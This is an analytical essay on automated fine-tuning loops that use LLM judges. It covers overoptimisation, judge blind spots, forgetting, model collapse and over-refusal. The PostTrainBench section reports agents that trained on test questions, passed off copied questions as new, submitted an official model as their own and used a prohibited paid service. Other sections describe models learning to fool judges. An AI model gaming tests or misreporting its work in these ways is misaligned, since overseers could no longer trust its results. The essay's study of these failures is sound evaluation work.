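### Pioneer Agent

Atreja and colleagues give their agent explicit rules for what to do after each score. A perfect score is 1, and a candidate that fails 10% of queries scores 0.90.

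| Score or event | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Analyse the failures and rebuild the dataset |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | Keep the dataset and change the settings, such as the learning rate or the number of passes over the data |
| Above 0.95 | Add two or three examples for each remaining failure pattern |
| Any fall from the previous round | Return to the previous dataset and settings |

The reasoning is that low scores usually come from bad data and middling ones from poor settings, while at high scores a large change is more likely to do harm. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but the paper reports no comparison with other thresholds. An assistant scoring 0.90 whose failures all involve false authorities probably needs more examples of false authorities, regardless of its learning rate.

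By default, the agent stops when it reaches its target of 0.96. It can lower this target if it concludes that training can't fix the remaining failures. When it repairs a deployed model, a new version must also get no more than two previously correct answers wrong, both on the current regression set and on the one from the previous checkpoint. A step limit ends runs that never reach the target.

In the experiments that began with only a task description, the agent produced these results.

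| Task | Model | Before training | First run | Best run | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | Llama 3.2-3B | 5.3% | 48.1% | 72.6% | 11 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Llama 3.2-3B | about 8% | 11.8% | 43.7% | 10 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | Llama 3.2-3B | about 0% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 9 |
| HumanEval, programming | Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 72.0% | 92.7% | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 87.8% | 93.3% | 13 |
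| XSum, news summaries (ROUGE-2) | Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | 13.0 | 17.9 | 13 |
| SAMSum, dialogue summaries (ROUGE-2) | Qwen3-8B | 13.4 | 21.8 | 25.4 | 11 |
| SMS spam (F1, from 0 to 1) | GLiNER2 | 0.159 | 0.983 | 0.997 | 10 |

ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. Some of the starting scores were low partly because the model didn't follow the answer format. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Llama tended to write new questions instead of choosing an answer. Iteration clearly helped on several tasks. The paper attributes 40% to 70% of the total improvement to the first run, but according to its own figures the share was 11% for GSM8K, 3% for HumanEval and zero for TriviaQA.

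On ARC-Challenge with Llama, the agent kept a graph of its attempts and could combine ideas from different branches. Training on worked reasoning instead of answers alone raised accuracy by about 21 points. A combination of two branches reached 72.6% in the sixth iteration, and five later attempts scored lower, between 68.7% and 72.4%.

The final scores come from the same validation questions that guided the search, which can inflate them. This can't explain a rise from 5% to 73%, but it may explain much of Qwen's 1.6-point gain on ARC-Challenge. If thirteen candidates were no better than the original model, the best of them would still score 1.4 points higher on average, by chance, on a set of 1,000 questions.

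A second set of experiments simulated a deployed model that receives increasingly corrupted data in three stages. The agent filtered the data and reverted to the previous model whenever a new one did worse. The baseline trained on everything, including many wrong answers. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, the agent's score rose from 75.9% to 77.6%, 79.1% and 81.2%, while the baseline's fell from 71.6% to 64.7%. The described split implies a test set of about 400 questions, so each of the agent's gains is about one standard error. Reverting to the previous model also guarantees that the agent's score never falls.

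Across seven such scenarios, the final gap between the agent and the baseline ranged from 16.5 to 43.0 points. Some of that gap already existed when both had trained only on clean data: 39.5 points on TriviaQA, and 21.3 of the final 22.6 on ARC-Challenge. In a fairer test on 572 GSM8K questions, every method received correct answers even for the corrupted inputs. Training on all the data scored 64.4%, training on clean data alone scored 71.2%, and the agent scored 72.2%, which is about six more correct answers than clean data alone.

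In a case study on CLINC150, a dataset of customer requests, the deployed classifier got 2,546 of 2,999 requests right, or 84.9%. The agent analysed the 453 failures, wrote a dataset of 1,254 examples and trained a model that got 450 of the 453 right. The paper describes this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the second figure covers only the earlier failures. Corrected versions of those failures were also in the training data, so the result mostly shows that the model learned its examples. A check on 198 requests that the old classifier had handled correctly found one new error, which is better evidence that the repair did little harm.

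In the other case study, a model meant to mark names of people, places and organisations marked far too many. The agent added examples that contained no names, switched to a larger model and raised the confidence required for marking a name to 0.99. F1 rose from 0.345 to 0.810. By the paper's estimates, complete runs cost between $3.48 and $54.98, so another round is cheap and the number of candidates can easily grow.

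### Would noise trigger these rules?

Reverting whenever the score falls would often mean reverting because of noise. If two equally good candidates each answer 200 queries independently, the second scores lower about 47% of the time. Even if the second has a true failure rate of 8% and the first 10%, the second scores lower about 22% of the time. Testing both candidates on the same queries makes both errors less common but does not eliminate them.

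In the CLINC150 run, for example, the agent added 17 examples to fix two remaining failures, but the score fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it returned to the earlier version. The drop was about four requests out of 453. Even if the new version failed on four more requests and fixed none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Returning to the earlier version was still reasonable, because that version was good and keeping it had no downside.

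During a long search, the rule can also reject real improvements, because the best candidate so far probably scored well partly by luck and every challenger has to match that score. Suppose the current best truly fails 10% of queries but failed only 12 of 200 when the company tested it. A challenger that truly fails 7% will fail 13 or more of 200 about 65% of the time, and the rule would then reject it. Testing both on new queries removes the advantage the current best got from luck.

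Noise matters mainly when a candidate's true score is close to a threshold. An assistant with a true score of 0.90 is more than two standard errors from 0.95 and almost five from 0.80, so a single test will rarely put it in the wrong band. At a true score of 0.82, it would test below 0.80 about 20% of the time, and the agent would rebuild a dataset that needed only minor changes. At 0.94, it would exceed 0.95 in 23% of tests and reach the stopping score of 0.96 in 15%. Over ten independent attempts at that level, the agent would have about an 80% chance of stopping early.

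The limit of two regressions becomes stricter as the regression set grows. If a harmless retraining changes 1% of correct answers to wrong ones, a candidate exceeds the limit about a third of the time on 198 questions and almost always on 1,000. Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed number because even one systematic regression deserves attention. But counting regressions doesn't show whether they are systematic, so someone has to read them.

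Stopping when scores no longer improve has the opposite weakness, because it can continue for too long. Thirty equally good candidates will set two or three new best scores after the first by luck alone, and each one appears to justify more rounds. The company can avoid both errors by retesting any candidate that sets a new best score or meets the target. It replaces the current best only if the new candidate also wins a question-by-question comparison on new queries, and it stops when several retested candidates in a row fail to win.

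## When the data come to fit the judge instead of the task

Testing on new queries helps the company avoid choosing a candidate that scored well by luck, but the same judge grades the new answers. A candidate that has got better at satisfying the judge without improving at the task will do as well on new queries as on old ones.

### How blind spots grow

Suppose the judge always fails an outright apology but usually passes a reply such as "Canberra is the official capital, although your professor is right that it's really Sydney." The company's expert would fail this reply because it leaves the user believing that Sydney is the capital, even though it names Canberra as the criteria require.

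The list of failures includes apologies but not half-concessions, so the data writer produces examples that correct only the apologies. When the judge screens these new examples, it lets through any half-concessions among them, and the next candidate trains on them as model answers. A candidate that half-concedes also scores better than one that apologises, so the company is more likely to keep it.

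If the failures a judge misses go unrepaired, its sensitivity falls even when the assistant learns no new faults. The company started with a true failure rate of 41.2%. At that rate, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 catches failures in 37.1% of answers and misses them in 4.1%. If each round halves the failures the judge catches and leaves the others alone, after three rounds it catches failures in 4.6% of answers and still misses them in 4.1%. The true failure rate has fallen to 8.8%, but the same judge now catches only 53% of the bad answers.

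Training on answers that the judge wrongly passed does more harm, because it can replace failures that the judge catches with failures that it misses. The table shows the expected results for 200 conversations with mistaken users before and after such a change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
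| Bad answers that the judge fails | 18 | 12 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 2 | 8 |
| Good answers that the judge fails | 9 | 9 |
| Observed failure rate | 13.5% | 10.5% |

The observed rate falls by three points, although the assistant gives in as often as before. The correction formula makes the error larger because it still uses a sensitivity of 0.90. The estimated true rate drops from 10% to 6.5%, so the company would believe it had removed a third of the failures.

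Lower sensitivity also weakens the screening of new examples. If 8% of the data writer's drafts are bad, a judge that catches 90% of them lets about 2 into a batch of 200, while one that catches 60% lets in about 7. The next candidate is then trained on more half-concessions, and the judge's sensitivity may fall again.

All of this can happen without any agent intending to cheat. Wahi notes that an optimiser favours cases where the judge's scores don't match performance on the task, because scores are easiest to raise there.

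### The overoptimisation curves

The classic measurements of this effect concern reward models, networks that learn to score answers from human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers, which they could compute at any point without paying people.

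They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. To measure how far either method had moved the model's answers from where they started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, d. For best-of-n sampling,

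d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

so n = 16 gives d = 1.35 and n = 1,000 gives d = 2.43.

The proxy score kept rising as d grew. The gold score rose at first and then fell, along the curves

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β · log d)

where R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The constant α describes how well optimisation works at the start, and β how quickly exploitation of the proxy eats up the gain. Each method has its own values of both. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at e, or about 2.7, times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it in an experiment up to n = 60,000.

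Best-of-n sampling covers this distance slowly. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at about n = 150 and return to its starting level only at about n = 24 million.

Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the expected gain in gold score is a fixed share of the gain in proxy score:

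share = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

For the thirty candidates of varying quality in the previous section, this share was 0.47. Under these assumptions, the gold score grows more slowly than the proxy score but never declines. A decline means either that the noise behaves differently than assumed or that the proxy has systematic errors that the optimiser can find. More validation questions reduce noise but not systematic errors.

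Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but they did not exploit the proxy more. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer can safely optimise against a proxy built from a given number of human comparisons.

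*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting the training for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so a developer can't assume that fixing one known bias will prevent overoptimization.

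These curves are a reason for caution about the loop, but they don't show how many rounds are safe. Nobody has estimated α and β for a data writer and a prompted judge, and Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation.

### A judge that accepts wrong answers more and more often

Prompted judges can fail the same way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer GSM8K problems and then judge its own answers without the answer key. These verdicts supplied the preferences for DPO training. The required answer format was deliberately short, to suppress the model's reasoning and keep its accuracy low. A program checked the final answers against the key, but neither the judge nor the training used its results.

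After two iterations, the judge's pass rate had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. In the most conservative of the three runs, the judge's specificity stayed at about 0.96 and its sensitivity fell from 0.35 to 0.09. The invented judge in the table above deteriorates in the same way, but less severely. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by about three points and the inflation disappeared. The judge's verdicts, rather than DPO itself, had therefore caused the inflation.

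Zhou then showed the same answers to other judges, which had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

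Putting all three judges into the training did not help, because the model learned to make errors that look right to judges in general. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, and the share accepted by a fourth judge, which Zhou kept out of the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was grading, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, but seeing a plausible answer first misled it. This procedure requires a judge that can do the task. In a separate test on programming problems, it made the weakest judge slightly worse.

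The company's judge already receives the correct fact, which prevents the simplest version of this failure. But the judge still has to decide whether a reply that half-concedes has kept its answer. Before showing it the expected answer, the company could ask the judge to write down which city the user would take to be the capital after reading the reply. A program would then compare that city with the expected answer.

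Zhou shows that a judge's pass rate can exceed a model's true accuracy by at most the share of answers the model gets wrong. When Zhou's model was allowed to reason, it was right 83.6% of the time and the gap after training was 8.6 points. If the assistant actually fails 10% of the time, the company's judge can overstate its success rate by at most 10 points. The danger is greater in new or difficult failure categories, where the assistant still fails often.

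With Gemma as both model and judge, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. Zhou's setting also puts more pressure on the data to fit the judge than most loops do, because the training data were the model's own answers, sorted by the judge. A data writer that composes fresh answers from known facts creates less of this pressure, but a loop that fine-tunes on the target model's answers that pass the judge comes close to Zhou's setting.

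### A loop that rewrites tables

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) tested a loop that regenerates outputs without training a model or changing any training data. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, converted pictures of tables into HTML, then scored the result, listed its errors and wrote a new version. Kim ran eight rounds, counting the first attempt, and afterwards scored every version against the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1.

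On 476 tables from FinTabNet, a collection of company reports, average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On 272 tables from OmniDocBench, which covers many kinds of document, the average hardly changed, although 25.7% of the tables got worse and 20.6% got better. Quality fell by more than 0.10 on 11.8% of the FinTabNet tables and 4.4% of the OmniDocBench tables, and the judge failed to detect these severe losses.

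The judge was also poor at choosing between versions. On FinTabNet it gave the same score to 49.1% of pairs of different versions. Compared with keeping the first attempt, picking the truly best version of each table would have raised average quality by 0.019, but picking the version with the highest judge score lowered it by 0.006 to 0.018, depending on how ties were broken.

However, the average decline came from repeated rewriting with no instruction to leave correct parts alone, not from the judge's comments. On 99 tables that Kim ran with and without the comments, quality fell by the same amount. In a typical case, the model turned a row label into a merged heading, which looked reasonable but no longer matched the correct table. In another experiment without the judge's comments, an instruction to preserve the structure cut the share of severe losses on FinTabNet from 3.6% to 0.8%.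 Without that instruction, the average loss in this experiment was only 0.003, so the original fall of 0.020 may partly reflect that particular run.

The study is therefore better evidence that a judge can miss improvements than that judging makes outputs worse. It still matters for training data, because a data writer that rewrites old examples does much the same job. The company should tell the data writer to change only what is wrong with an example.

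### Selecting with a test and training against it

A developer can use a test to shape training, or only to accept or reject finished models. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce a good model, and a test passes 90% of good models and fails 90% of bad ones. Of 100 models, the test passes 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries new ideas until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being good.

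Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. If a small change to the weights lets a bad model pass without making it good, training will probably find that change. Good and bad models then all pass, so passing no longer helps distinguish them. The chance that a passing model is good is back to about 10%, even though the test was just as accurate in both cases.

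The loop falls between these cases. The judge's score never enters the loss, but the developer doesn't discard a failed candidate and start from an unrelated idea either. The data writer learns something about the failure and repairs the data. Of the 100 models, 81 are bad and fail. Let r be the share of these for which the repair that gets the model through the test also makes it good. If the developer repairs every failed model until it passes, the chance that a passing model is good is

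10% + 81% · r

With r = 0, the result is 10%, the same as with training against the test. It rises to 37% with r = 1/3 and 83% with r = 0.9. Repairing gives a better result than discarding once r exceeds about 0.49. It also takes less compute, since a developer who discards failures trains between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

The value of r therefore depends largely on whether the data writer fixes causes or symptoms. A writer that sees the failed conversations can write examples that fit them, which lowers r. A writer that sees only a description of the failure category has to fix something more general, unless the judge misses some failures in that category. Half-concessions pass the test without removing the fault, and each such repair also lowers r.

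A second test that did not influence the repairs remains fully informative. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, passing it raises a 37% chance to 84%, and a 10% chance to 50%. If the same judge grades both tests, the errors are not independent, and passing the second is weaker evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. In practice, perhaps nearly all of a developer's ideas work or nearly none do, and selection then adds little. Selection also needs a reasonable share of good ideas to start with and a test that separates good models from bad ones reasonably well. If only 1% of ideas are good and good models are only twice as likely as bad ones to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

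Skye and Eam's loop shows why the second test is worth having. Their agent trained dozens of candidates to make an open model refuse harmful requests. Over-refusal could rise by no more than five points, and the chosen candidate met that limit on the validation set. On the held-out set, its over-refusal rate rose from zero to 7.2%. Chance could explain the excess, because the set contained only 116 harmless questions, but the candidate still failed a condition it had appeared to meet.

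### What to keep out of training

Skye and Eam also cite dragonover's article *Alignment train-test splits should be sacred* to support the view that evaluations should differ genuinely from training techniques. By this standard, the company should never train on invented documents or facts that have supposedly changed, the two categories it has reserved.

On the other hand, there is a case for broader training data. The assistant gives in to 25% of mistaken users in the categories reserved for testing, compared with 4% in the others. A developer who knows about this weakness and leaves it alone is relying on good behaviour in familiar situations to carry over to unfamiliar ones, which evidently hasn't happened here. Adding examples of the missing situations would probably help, and if those situations are also the most serious, it seems odd to save them for the test.

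But once the company trains on the reserved categories, it can no longer tell how the assistant handles unfamiliar ones. The rate on invented documents might fall from 25% to 4% while the rate on the next unfamiliar trick stays at 25%. Training on staged situations also risks teaching the model to recognise them and behave well only in those.

The company can use invented documents for both training and testing, as long as it doesn't test a version on the same material it was trained on. After the final test of one version, it can move those documents into training, then reserve a new category before work on the next version begins. Good new categories are hard to think of, so this takes effort each time. I expect most developers would accept that effort for faults that would be disastrous in use.

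Developers can also compromise a separate test by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily put optimisation pressure on properties they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations may then mislead them badly. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) In the company's loop, the data writer could create this pressure just by reading an old report that quotes the held-out conversations.

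### Agents that train for a benchmark

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when their only goal is a benchmark score. Each agent received a base model, not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions, along with one benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single GPU. It could collect any data and use any training method, but it could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Four base models and seven benchmarks gave 28 combinations. A language model checked each run for cheating, and flagged runs received the base model's score.

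The table compares the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, with the base models and with the official versions that their developers fine-tuned. All figures are percentages averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with worked examples in the prompt | Best agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
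| BFCL, calls to software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench, medical advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval, programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks where official fine-tuning brought smaller gains. The agent tripled the base models' average score but reached less than half that of the official versions. The gain over the base models is also less impressive than it looks, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. A few worked examples in the prompt fix much of that without any training. The agent scores five points higher than base models prompted this way, and function calling accounts for the entire difference.

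On narrow targets, models trained by agents sometimes score higher than the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on BFCL, where Google's own version scored 67%. An agent trained SmolLM3 to 91% on the same benchmark, against 84% for the official model, and on GPQA an agent-trained model scored 33% against 31%. But the official versions also have to chat, write and work in several languages, and Rank and colleagues point out that a model trained for one benchmark is less general. Some of the agent-trained models may therefore be worse at things nobody measured.

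Almost all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning and spent their effort revising data and settings, much as in the loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% roughly six months later. At that pace, these scores are probably already out of date.

The checks for cheating found 23 cases of contaminated training data across five agents. Some agents trained directly on the test questions, and some presented copied questions as newly written ones. Others wrote examples to match particular test failures or used public datasets that contained material derived from the test. Separately, one agent submitted an official model as its own work, and another used a paid service that its instructions prohibited. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, received 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, received none. The checker was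 a language model, so it may have missed some cases and flagged some runs without violations.

One of these practices is uncomfortably close to normal work in the loop. Rank and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent reads its failures question by question and writes examples to match them, because the same questions produce the final score. The data writer in the loop may do something similar with the open validation questions, which is legitimate only because the company reports its final result on other questions.

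### Signs of overfitting and how to check for them

The clearest sign that the data are fitting the judge instead of the task is that the judge's scores improve while people's grades of the same answers do not. The company can check for this by having its expert grade a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. An expert who reads only the failed answers can find good answers that the judge wrongly failed, but not bad ones that it wrongly passed. In the table at the start of this section, about 1.2% of the passed answers are bad before the change and 4.5% after it. A sample of 60 would contain an average of 0.7 bad answers before the change and 2.7 after it, too few to distinguish the two cases reliably. A sample of 300, perhaps collected over several rounds, would contain about 3 and 13.

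The pattern among the missed failures matters as much as their number. If all eight are unrelated, they are probably ordinary judge errors. But if six of them name the right city and then give in, the company has found a blind spot in the judge and should search the training set for similar examples.

Changes in style are a weaker clue. In Zhou's main experiment, the answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average, while in the runs with Gemma the outputs became longer. A steady change in either direction is a reason to read some answers, but a stable length is little evidence that the data still fit the task.

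A second judge is cheaper than an expert. It should come from a different developer and should not be used to select the training data or the candidate. The company then checks whether the two judges start to disagree more. In Zhou's experiment, comparing the training judge with Llama would have revealed the problem, because the training judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose by 25.5 points and Llama's by only 8.8. Gemma's rose by 15.4 points to almost the same level as the training judge's, so a developer who had chosen Gemma as the second judge would have seen the two agree more closely as the problem grew. Growing disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but judges that agree may still be making the same mistakes.

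A different test can remove the judge from the measurement. After the assistant has replied to the mistaken user, the company can add one more message: "So which city should I write on the form? One word, please." A program then compares the answer with the stored fact. An assistant that half-conceded may well write "Sydney", whatever the judge thought of its previous reply. This check doesn't cover tone or helpfulness, and it will occasionally misread an odd answer, but the assistant can't improve its result by sounding convincing. The company should keep the results away from the data writer, or this test will stop being reliable, as the first one did.

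Less artificial evaluations also matter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes combining fixed tests with observation of models in real use and agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. In one study, some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where the measured rates were wrong. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also followed up their agents' benchmark results with a held-out benchmark and audits in longer conversations.

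If these checks reveal a blind spot, another round with the same judge will probably make it worse. The company should first remove or relabel the bad examples that the judge accepted and add the missed failures to the judge's criteria. After recalibrating the judge and regrading the saved candidates, it may find that the best one came from several rounds earlier.

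## What else changes in the model over the rounds

Even a judge without blind spots grades only the answers to the validation questions. Training also changes the model's behaviour on many other inputs, and each round of the loop can make those changes larger. The assistant may lose abilities, learn from an ever narrower dataset, become wary of harmless requests, or start to treat test conversations differently from real ones.

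### Forgetting

A model that trains on new data can get worse at things it did well before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The weights that determine whether the assistant defends "Canberra" are also used for arithmetic, so training can damage its arithmetic without raising the SFT loss, which is computed only on the answers in the training set. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning even on benign datasets weakens a model's earlier safety training.

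The usual remedy is to mix general post-training examples into the repair data. If m is the general share, the loss becomes

L = (1 − m) · L_repair + m · L_general

Developers seldom publish the data they used to make a model safe. *GR-SAP* (2026) collects prompts and uses the model's own answers as a substitute for the missing dataset. Zhang and colleagues likewise had each target model answer prompts from DOLCI, a post-training dataset, before fine-tuning, then mixed the answers into the fine-tuning data.

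These answers have nothing new to teach the model, but they do hold it in place. Let p₀ be the starting model and p the model in training. If the answers are random samples from p₀, the general loss is on average

L_general = H(p₀) + KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where H(p₀), the entropy of the starting model's answers, is a constant. The second term, the KL divergence, grows as the two models' answers to these prompts move apart.

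This also holds back the repair. Near the starting point, the KL term grows with the square of the distance that the weights have moved, while the repair loss falls roughly in proportion to it. If the slope of the repair loss is g and the curvature of the KL term is h, the two forces balance at a distance of

(1 − m) · g / (m · h)

Raising m from 15% to 85% shortens that distance by a factor of 32. The real factor is smaller, because the repair examples pull less strongly once the model has learned them, and training may stop before it reaches the balance. The shorter distance is still a clear drawback of a large general share.

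Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved A3 from Qwen 2.5-7B to Llama 3.1-8B. On Qwen, they had compared A3 with a fixed mix of 15% general data and 85% repair data. The same settings cut Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, from 46% to 12%, which is little better than guessing because most of the questions have ten options. When A3's agent chose the settings for Llama, it spent 85% of the training budget on general data. With only 15% left for the repair, the safety failure rate fell by little more than 2% and the over-refusal rate by about 6%.

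A developer can use a high share of general data without cutting repair examples, if the budget allows a larger training set. With 1,700 repair examples, an 85% general share requires about 11,300 examples in total. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend including safety data in the general post-training dataset from the start, so that the finished assistant doesn't need repair. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports a similar idea one stage earlier. Mixing post-training data into the initial training of a 135-million-parameter model helped it retain what it had learned when it was later fine-tuned, in all four training pipelines tested. However, that model is tiny, and a company that adapts someone else's assistant can't change the assistant's earlier training.

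Such a company can lower the learning rate, or use a method that one of Chen and colleagues' agents recorded in its notes on the literature. In this method, a frozen copy of the original assistant is given only the question about Australia's capital. The assistant in training is given the same question plus the claim about the professor, and writes an answer. Training then moves the probability it assigns to each piece of that answer towards the frozen copy's. Some examples contain no pressure in either prompt, which helps preserve ordinary behaviour. According to the agent's notes, two recent papers found that this kind of training causes far less forgetting than SFT on answers from another source.

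### Losses that a capability check misses

A developer can only correct forgetting that the capability check detects. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues report three capability test scores for ten models, each trained with the best method for one kind of failure. On MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, eight of the ten models scored at least as high as before. On GSM8K, the model trained against reward hacking lost 10.0 points and the one trained against social bias lost 5.0. The losses were most consistent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. All ten scores fell, five of them by between 9.5 and 12.0 points.

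All ten methods still passed, because their confidence intervals overlapped with those of the original models. If each score has a standard error of s, two 95% intervals separate only when the fall exceeds

2 × 1.96 · s = 3.92 s

An ordinary test of the difference between two independent scores requires a smaller fall:

1.96 · √2 · s = 2.77 s

With the same number of questions, the ordinary test would detect losses above about 8 to 9 points instead of 11 to 13, and all five large falls would fail it.

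Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases. If training had no effect on instruction following, and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The cases aren't fully independent, since every model answered the same 200 prompts, but chance is still a poor explanation. The true losses may be larger than the measured ones, because only methods that passed the check were eligible, which favours those that were lucky on the capability tests.

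The company can measure changes more precisely with the same questions by comparing the assistants' results on each question. If training changes the result on 10% of questions, about 960 questions give a 95% margin of error of two points. The company should always compare each candidate with the original assistant, because if it compared each one with the previous candidate, a loss of three points per round could pass six times in a row and add up to 18 points. The tests should also cover the tasks customers use the assistant for, because it could keep good scores in mathematics and general knowledge but lose the ability to fill in a form.

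### When models write each round's examples

The dataset can deteriorate as well. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then repeatedly had the latest model generate a replacement dataset and trained the next model on it. Rare content tends to disappear first, because a finite sample may miss it and the next model then can't learn it. After several generations, the models produced repetitive text that had little to do with the original. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the decline was minor.

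Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the collapse came from throwing the old data away. They worked out the case of linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the error of the first model, and let every generation produce the same amount of data. After n generations the error is

n · E if new data replace the old

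E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if new data join the old

After ten generations, the error is 10 E in the first case and 1.55 E in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65 E. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so the squared error it adds shrinks as 1/n². Experiments with models that generate text, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

Most loops already keep their old data, and the new data usually comes from a separate model that the loop doesn't train. That model may write narrow examples, but they don't become narrower each round unless it imitates its own earlier examples. A loop that trains the target model on its own answers is closer to the setting Shumailov and colleagues studied.

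Keeping the old data protects less against a consistent preference than against random error. Suppose 20% of the mistaken users in the company's original conversations are angry and the rest are polite, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of polite. The data writer exaggerates whatever is common in the examples it imitates by raising these odds to the power 1.25. In each of five rounds, it writes a batch as large as the original dataset.

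| What the data writer imitates | What happens to the new batch | Angry users in the dataset after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The previous batch | It replaces the dataset | 1.4% |
| The whole dataset | It joins the dataset | 13% |
| The original conversations only | It joins the dataset | 16% |

In the second row, the share keeps falling each round because each batch is slightly more one-sided than the last. In the third row, it levels off at 15%. This is another reason to generate only from original examples, as the full version of LLM2LLM did.

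Another defence is to verify the new examples before training on them. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, also from 2024, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues studied models that calculate the eigenvalues of matrices and models that summarise news. Both got worse when trained on unfiltered generated data, and selecting the examples with a verifier could prevent this even when the verifier was imperfect. The judge can serve as the verifier in the loop, but it checks examples one at a time, so it would pass a batch of 200 correct conversations in which every user is polite and cites a professor.

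The company has to look at the whole batch to catch narrowing. It can count how often each tone, subject and kind of authority occurs, and compare the shares with those in real conversations. If angry users have nearly vanished, a quota will bring them back, like the quotas MNN-Pocket's agents set for each failure category and language.

### Growing over-refusal

The loop starts from a lopsided list of errors, in which the company's assistant failed with 80 users who were mistaken and 10 who were right. If the data writer produces 200 examples in the same proportion, the assistant should keep its answer in about 178 of them, so a model that never changes its answer gets 89% right. The next round may reveal that the model has learned to do this, since the over-refusal rate includes cases where the user is right. A3's harmless counterparts are meant to prevent the problem.

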